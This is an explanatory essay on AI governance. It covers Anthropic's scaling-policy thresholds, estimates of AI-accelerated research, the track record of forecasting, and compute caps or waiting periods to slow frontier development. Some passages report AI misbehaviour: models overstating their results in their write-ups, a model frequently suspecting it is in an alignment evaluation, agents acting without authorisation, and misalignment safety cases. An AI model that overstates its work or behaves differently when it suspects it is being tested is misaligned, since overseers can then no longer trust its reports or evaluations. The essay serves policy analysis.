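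Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI in important settings, and the automation of research. For each, it gives both the company's plans and its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The early hope of setting both thresholds and tests in advance has largely gone.

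### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold for automated research is the most precise of the four, and Anthropic has already had to apply it. The threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic compares that speed with both the speed it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen, without such help, over at least three generations of models.

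"Twice as fast" means two years of normal progress in one. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold requires growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since progress also depends on other inputs, such as compute.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to the middle of July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but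 considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. The dispute resembles the one over biology, even though this threshold is numerical.

In early November, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judging from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the private material. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

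A company that waited for firm proof of faster progress would probably act too late. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Kinniment and colleagues also find that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Acting on expectation addresses this problem, but the threshold then depends on the company's forecasts, and Zinner notes that outsiders cannot see enough of these forecasts to judge them. In its later filing, Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

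Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than readers of the 2023 policy might have expected. Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on security, keep records of all important AI development work and have AI systems search them for threats, systematically test its models' tendencies, and get outside review of its reports on all this. These measures are useful, and some would help people notice a loss of control, but none of them is a halt. Anthropic did slow down at the end of November. It delayed a training run, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei listed these steps as "voluntary actions", and no trigger required them.

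### Stopping when a safety case fails

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry now rely less on fixed levels of safeguards and more on safety cases. A developer whose model reaches a threshold should make a strong argument that the model will not cause catastrophe, and outside bodies should eventually decide whether the argument is good enough. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which should stop if tests leave the model's safety uncertain, not only if they show danger.

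The August Risk Report contains such an argument. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment. Anthropic gives evidence for each claim and lists ways it could be wrong, including that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

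Under safety-case-based pacing, a company whose safety argument failed to convince auditors would have to halt development until it had answered them. Westover (2026) makes two main objections in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project. The first is that releasing a dangerous model is only one way an AI company can do harm. Spies could steal its algorithms or an unreleased model and use them without safeguards. The second is that a rule about releases may act too late. Westover compares relying on such a rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

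If-then commitments would have drawbacks even if auditors could judge every model perfectly. A company's promise to stop later is hard to believe, while slowing down now shows that the company is serious and gives governments time to negotiate. Companies might also hold back models, or not test them on tasks where they could misbehave, to avoid trouble with the auditors. The public would then know less about how capable AI had become.

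Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would probably carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Regulators might also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover adds that the system could instead stop a company for too long, allowing an adversary to overtake it. The two worries are compatible, because judgement without clear principles could err either way.

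The argument for judging models by risk is that cruder limits ignore what makes a model dangerous. A compute limit treats a secure, carefully tested model the same as a recklessly developed one of the same size, and gives a company no reason to improve its safeguards. Anthropic's policy also leaves room for better tests and safeguards that nobody could have specified in advance. Westover accepts that risk assessment should influence the pace of AI development, but objects to relying on it alone while the science is immature. As a stopgap, Westover would have the US government slow AI research directly, for instance by banning the use of models less than six months old in that research, and use the time gained to develop better assessment methods.

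Recent reviews show both the promise and the limits of outside judgement. METR said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company had not declared. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Auditors with the power to halt a company would need access and independence that do not depend on its permission. Westover's second objection is harder to answer than the first, because even auditors with both would lack a science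 of risk assessment, which does not yet exist.

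## How well AI progress and its dangers can be foreseen

Auditors make a forecast when they judge a safety argument, and so does a government when it decides whether to start a two-year repair programme. The first factual question that divides the three stances is how accurate such forecasts can be. If people can foresee dangers well, they have time to prepare and can wait for the right moment to steer. Otherwise, waiting for a clear warning is risky, and there is a stronger case for slowing down early or building defences that help whatever happens.

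Forecasters have very different records in predicting AI's test scores, what happens when people put it to work, and its dangers. Arguments about AI often use success or failure at one kind of forecast to support a claim about another.

### Test scores

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields. Others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Both groups had thought the actual AI results unlikely, as the probabilities they gave to those results show:

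| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, but this assumes the results were independent. The same rapid progress in language models drove all four, so the forecasters' one large mistake about the pace of progress affected every answer.

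Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the formula. The comparison slightly favours the formula, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The forecasters expected too little of software, but they weren't simply sceptical of new technology, because they expected too much of green technology that requires building equipment. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

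The institute also runs a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that the panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were promising. The company heads have been closer so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

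Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

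Todd gives two reasons why his own early forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his estimates about halfway between the old pace and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also misread how scores rise. When a score goes from 2 per cent to 4, it is natural to expect another two points next time. But if steady progress doubles the score in each period, four more periods take it to 64 per cent, while adding two points each time takes it only to 12. (No score can keep doubling near the top.)

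Both mistakes are easy to correct, and Todd says his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters now risk overcorrecting. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that experts in an older survey had dated six milestones too early and six too late. Todd's 18 months cover a single period of fast progress, and anyone who adds a large allowance for underestimation is assuming that progress will stay that fast.

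### When AI could take over AI research

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading company with an automated coder would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using the AI for software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates very little in August but felt somewhat more confident, because their model and evidence had improved.

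Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a good deal. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest in the group, had given it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The group now also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

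The AI Futures Project made the change mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. From METR's figures, the group estimates that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of so much acceleration by November was less than 4 per cent. A government that planned around the date he forecast in August would have lost at least a year of its expected lead time in under three months.

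The new dates depend heavily on one uncertain number. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, explains how METR arrived at it. On an index that combines many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as many. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions. METR then guessed that AI is now responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. That is roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the figure of 1.7. If the ratio were really 1.1, the same share would mean that AI had made progress only about 8 per cent faster.

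Simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is less informative than it seems, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The group is also extrapolating with a model it has only partly fixed, because it could not firmly establish why the model had recently been so wrong.

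Forecasts of what happens next similarly range from dramatic to cautious. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic withheld some of the relevant evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute is less sure, and its *Technical primer* gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

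One sign of slower progress is a test that Epoch AI published on 7 October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method.

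METR and Epoch AI could both be right. METR estimated how fast a company advances when people direct large amounts of AI labour, and the AI Security Institute notes that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a good idea themselves. Its result matters for the 2027 forecast because the AI Futures Project's full model typically assumes that AI's research judgement in September 2026 matched that of a median researcher. Models that recover 2 or 15 per cent of a human advance don't look like median researchers. But a median researcher might not have invented that method either, and one task is a small sample. The test is a good reason to doubt the February 2027 date and a weaker reason to doubt the end of 2027.

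### Paid work and the wider economy

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than most tests because it gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

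The index was new in October 2025, so forecasters had no established trend to extend, but they could have borrowed one from METR's time horizons. If the score had doubled every seven months, as the horizons did from 2019 to 2025, it would have reached about 9 per cent by November 2026. At METR's faster rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would have reached about 20 per cent, very close to the results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored twice that, so a forecaster who chose the faster trend would have underestimated its score by one doubling, or a little over four months of progress. That is a small error in time, but there is a big practical difference between an agent that completes one project in five and one that completes two.

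Forecasts of how much people would use and pay for AI were also too low, though by less. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even "AI 2027" underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion. But the scenario greatly overestimated the length of the tasks AI would be completing in ordinary offices, and the AI Futures Project judged in August that events overall had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted.

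Effects on the economy as a whole have been small, as most forecasters expected. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Thompson's summary that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. They explain the small effects by the steps between an ability and its economic effect, which don't get faster just because a model scores higher on a test. Somebody has to build a product around the ability, companies have to reorganise their work, and regulators may have to approve.

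The record so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but it doesn't yet distinguish their view from its main rivals. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he too expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. The simplest formula would also have predicted no large change yet, and such formulas do well until the year when something changes. The Remote Labor Index suggests that one possible obstacle, AI's inability to finish whole projects, is shrinking quickly. If growth and employment still look ordinary after agents can do most freelance projects well, that will be much stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the labour market of early 2026 is.

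### Why danger is harder to foresee

Slow economic effects give little reassurance about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A new AI capability can be dangerous within weeks, while its effect on employment is still too small to measure.

Estimates of the danger from AI differ far more than estimates of its test scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, while Amodei has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 per cent. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. The disagreement is wider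 than the difference between these figures, because the experts' estimates cover all AI-related catastrophes and the other two cover only extinction.

Waiting will not do much to narrow the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7 per cent and the second 90 per cent. Someone who began by trusting them equally should then favour the first by only about 53 to 47. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the second, but it would come too late to be useful.

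In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast well over a year or two disagreed about the distant dangers. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. A government that asked the best short-range forecasters about extinction would get much the same range of answers as if it had chosen participants at random.

Tests of dangerous abilities should give earlier evidence, but they become less informative as models improve. A test can distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one only if at least one of them still fails part of it. FrontierMath had little room left to measure progress by September 2026, and Anthropic has been unable to tell from easy biology tests whether its models are dangerous. New tests have to be harder, so they cost more and take longer to make. Epoch AI has also found that when a model has read about an answer, a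 correct response no longer shows that the model could have found the answer itself.

Trials with volunteers tell researchers more, but they are slow. If a trial takes a year from recruitment to results, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models at the end can handle tasks about ten times as long as the tested model could, so researchers will have measured the danger of an obsolete model. The delay matters more if AI speeds up its own development, and the AI Security Institute warns that progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

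The AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would leave much of the danger unknown, because the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, what else they need, and what defenders have done in the meantime. Successful warnings also make forecasts harder to judge afterwards. If a forecast of AI-assisted attacks persuades hospitals to fix their systems, the attacks may fail, and the forecaster will appear to have exaggerated.

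### Forecasts that could settle the disagreement

The next tournament questions will be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If the AI Futures Project is right, the answer will come about three years too late to guide the most important decisions. A "no" would also change few minds, since both groups expected it.

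A more useful question would be about an event short of a disaster that will be settled within about a year and on which the two sides really disagree. Suppose pessimists give the event a 70 per cent chance and sceptics give it 10. Someone who had trusted both equally should favour the pessimists by 7 to 1 if it happens, and the sceptics by 3 to 1 if it doesn't. Each side's forecast also has to follow from its beliefs about AI's dangers. Otherwise the question will test forecasting skill, which proved to be of little help with long-term risk in the tournament.

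The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 nearly meets this standard. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods give a date by the end of that year, and the latest estimate is mid-2028. But outsiders can't observe which researchers a company would rather keep. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has already delayed its next training run, so people could argue afterwards about whether that assumption held.

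Forecasters could address both problems by agreeing now on how long a delay counts as substantial and by predicting the results of two measurements in mid-2027. METR would repeat its estimate at Anthropic and at one or more rivals, and Epoch AI would repeat its test with a method that no model had seen. If AI has by then tripled the speed of progress, and models can recover most of a human invention's gain, sceptics will have few arguments left about the pace of research. If the acceleration is still about 1.7 times and models still recover only a small part of the gain, the 2027 forecast will look badly wrong. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), which grew out of a workshop where experts disagreed about how far automation could go, also looks for new evidence that could show which of them is right.

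Asking many forecasting questions has become cheap. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. Researchers still need to find out how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how much a waiting period would reduce the chance of a serious accident. The answers are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had made the opposite choice about the waiting period.

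A forecast of research speed would not tell us how much harm AI will do, so that needs a separate forecast. Amodei's September warning about a destructive swarm of agents is a good starting point because it covered a definite period, the next six to twelve months. But he said only that this could happen, so nobody can score it. Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project could each state the probability that AI agents acting without authorisation will do at least $100 million of damage to outside companies by September 2027. That is far less damage than Amodei fears, but far more than OpenAI's agents did in July. We would know the result at about the time when AI takes over the research in the AI Futures Project's simplest extrapolation.

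## How much time limits on AI development can buy

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, governments and companies have about a year at most to prepare. People who want to steer hope to give them longer by limiting AI development. The second factual question that divides the three stances is how much time such limits would add. A limit could leave time for a treaty or a large repair programme if it delayed dangerous capabilities by two years, but not if it delayed them by only a few days.

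The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several limits could buy, from a few days to about a year. The estimates differ mostly because the limits slow different parts of AI development.

### Capping the compute for research

A frontier company uses its compute to develop more capable models, to serve customers, and for smaller tasks such as safety research. A compute cap limits the share that goes into developing capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities and 19 per cent on customers. Under a cap, capabilities might get 20 per cent and customers 51 per cent, with more compute also going to safety work and safeguards against misuse. The company could then sell more of its product while developing new models more slowly.

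Outsiders have to be able to check a cap, and they cannot tell what a chip is doing by looking at it. The proposal therefore has four steps:

- Logging: The company records every job on its chips, including the hours used, who or what started the job, the model and data involved, and whether the results feed into training.
- Classification: The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and staff sort the jobs. Experiments, training runs and the preparation of training data count as capabilities research. So does the work of AI agents that help with them.
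- Disclosure: The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It adds an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
- Audit: An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

A law or an agreement between companies could then set the ceiling. Larsen and Dean use 15 per cent in their main estimate.

Classifying research is the hardest step. Larsen and Dean have no precise definition of capabilities research, so they include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That closes a loophole, but some alignment research has both effects and would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for room under the cap.

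### Making researchers wait for new models

A waiting period restricts which models may help with research, without limiting compute. Amodei suggests that for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company should not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models, and that a government agency should be able to extend the wait. The wait is meant to keep companies from reaching what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has begun a 14-day version.

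*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a lag from a freeze. Under a lag, researchers use models that are a set number of months old, so the permitted models keep improving. Under a freeze, no model above a set level of capability may help with AI research. Either rule can cover only a company's internal use of its models or its customers' use as well.

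A cap on compute slows research immediately, whether the ideas come from people or AI systems, because a company can run fewer experiments and AI agents and must train smaller models. A waiting period before researchers may use a new model has little effect while AI contributes little to research or each new model is only slightly better than the last, but its effect grows as progress speeds up. If the wait is 75 days and time horizons double every 3.6 months, as they have recently, the newest model can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the one researchers may use. If time horizons doubled every month, it could handle tasks more than five times as long.

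The choice between caps and waiting periods partly depends on what has made AI research faster. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50 per cent. If Tadepalli is right, a cap would slow more of what is driving the acceleration than METR's estimate implies, and a waiting period would slow less. Elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and say that the best policy, leaving politics aside, would combine them.

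### The estimates

The AI Futures Project estimates delays to different milestones, so the rows below are not strictly comparable. A "superhuman AI researcher" would fully automate AI research. The intelligence explosion is the period of very rapid progress the project expects once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

| Limit | What the estimate measures | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
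|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research | Delay to the intelligence explosion | About a year | The cap starts in January 2027 |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model |
| The same waiting period | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | As above |
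| Waiting period of 14 days | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | The rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress |
| The same waiting period | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | As above |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Delay to dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Other research continues |

The waiting periods delay the later milestone more than the earlier one because their effects accumulate. Researchers working with an older model take longer to produce the next one, which then reaches researchers later still.

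Lifland calls the assumption behind the 60-to-90-day estimates generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might improve its models in many small steps without triggering the wait. The 14-day figures are for a rule that stays in force, but Anthropic has adopted its wait as an experiment.

The six-week delay in the last row would set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. It postpones pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas, improve algorithms and refine existing models. The run that starts in January can use what they learn, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. The company mainly loses the new model's help with research for six weeks. If that help would have made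 research 5 to 7 per cent faster, going without it for 42 days means losing two or three days of progress. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). This takes people away from capabilities research itself, so it could delay dangerous capabilities by more than postponing the training run does.

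Both waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. The project's modelling also did not predict the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

A rough calculation suggests that a year is at least a reasonable order of magnitude for the delay from the cap. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company cut capabilities research from 66 per cent of its compute to 15 per cent, that research would have 4.4 times less compute. Since 4.4^0.45 is about 1.95, software progress would be about half as fast, and a year's work would take about two years. The slowdown would be greater in practice, because AI agents do part of the labour and run on the same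 chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes compute even more important, with a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. This result assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone. If it can, limits on compute will delay progress less than the model implies.

### What wears a limit down

A cap on the share of compute a company can use for capabilities research weakens as its total compute grows. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that Anthropic's spending on compute recently doubled in about six months, though he treats this as a fast case. At that rate, a company that cut capabilities research from 66 to 15 per cent of its compute would be using as much compute for it as before in about 13 months. The company would still be behind where it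 would have been without the cap, but regulators would have to lower the cap every few months to hold the absolute amount of research compute steady.

Competition makes it hard for one company to accept a limit alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a company that slowed down for a year on its own would no longer be at the frontier. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures would help, since a company could prove it had slowed down and rivals could follow without having to trust it. Even with that proof, a rival may still prefer to take the lead.

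A limit that covers all American companies removes that problem but leaves the one with China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may reach nine months as China's developers struggle with export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Even a 12-month lead is no longer than the delay Larsen and Dean expect from their cap.

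Open-weight models put a practical limit on how long a waiting period can be. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. If the gap is similar for AI research, a company that waits 90 days still works with better models than anyone can download. But if the wait were nine months, a rival not bound by the rules could do its research with a more capable open-weight model than law-abiding companies were using.

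Theft is most damaging when a limit delays training but does not restrict other research. The company then accumulates better algorithms that it has not yet used, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". Spies could steal these algorithms and use them first. Even without theft, progress could jump when regulators allowed the training run. Lifland therefore prefers limits that slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as the training of new models.

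Companies can also misreport what they do. Dean and Larsen (2026), writing on the proposal's own website, worry about executives who lie and about conspiracies hidden from executives. A company might also get around the cap without lying outright, by doing research on computers outside the audit or by giving capabilities work a more innocent label. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand pressure from companies, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent could really be using 21. By Tadepalli's formula, the cap would then provide only about 70 per cent of the extra time.

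A waiting period avoids the argument over what counts as capabilities research in general, but Lifland thinks it needs much the same auditing. Inspectors have to check that no job inside the company is running the restricted model, that nobody outside is using it to do research for the company, and that the company isn't using a rival's new model instead.

### Slowing the leader also slows the followers

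Comparing a one-year delay with a 6-to-12-month lead assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present speed. That is doubtful if, as Lifland and colleagues argue, slower progress at the American frontier leaves them less to copy.

According to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this may make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast as its counterpart's when their models are equally capable. At that speed, its lead should grow. If the lead stays at several months, Chinese companies are probably making up much of the difference with ideas and models from abroad.

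If both companies spend 66 per cent of their compute on capabilities research, the American company could cut its share to about 19 per cent and still have as much research compute as the Chinese one. At 15 per cent, it would have about four-fifths as much, and on Parrack's figures its research would be roughly 10 per cent slower. A year at that pace would shorten its lead by a little over a month, so a 15 per cent cap would not immediately put the Chinese company ahead.

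This reasoning depends on the advantage lasting and on Chinese companies staying separate. Parrack considers that export controls might fail and that China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. A pooled Chinese project would have much more compute than the single company in the example, so the 15 per cent permitted to the American company might be far too little. Theft could also erase a lead overnight, with or without a cap. Parrack notes that the companies are not on track to withstand a hostile state's spies, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down.

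Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might barely slow the United States. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might avoid such setbacks. In that case, pacing would also gain less time than the estimates suggest, and its benefit would come from fewer accidents.

### What the time is worth

A delay reduces risk only through what people do with it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to use the six weeks to improve security and alignment before training began, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Better protection against theft could be worth having before the next model exists, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. But the delay shouldn't count as six extra weeks for everyone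 else to prepare.

Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or Plan S. Plan A's chip monitoring needs a year or two to develop, so one year would be long enough only if development goes well. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two in total, so the same delay could be enough for him.

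Safety researchers might also use more compute instead of more time. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking that compute from customers, which doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, with taking it from capabilities research, which delays them.

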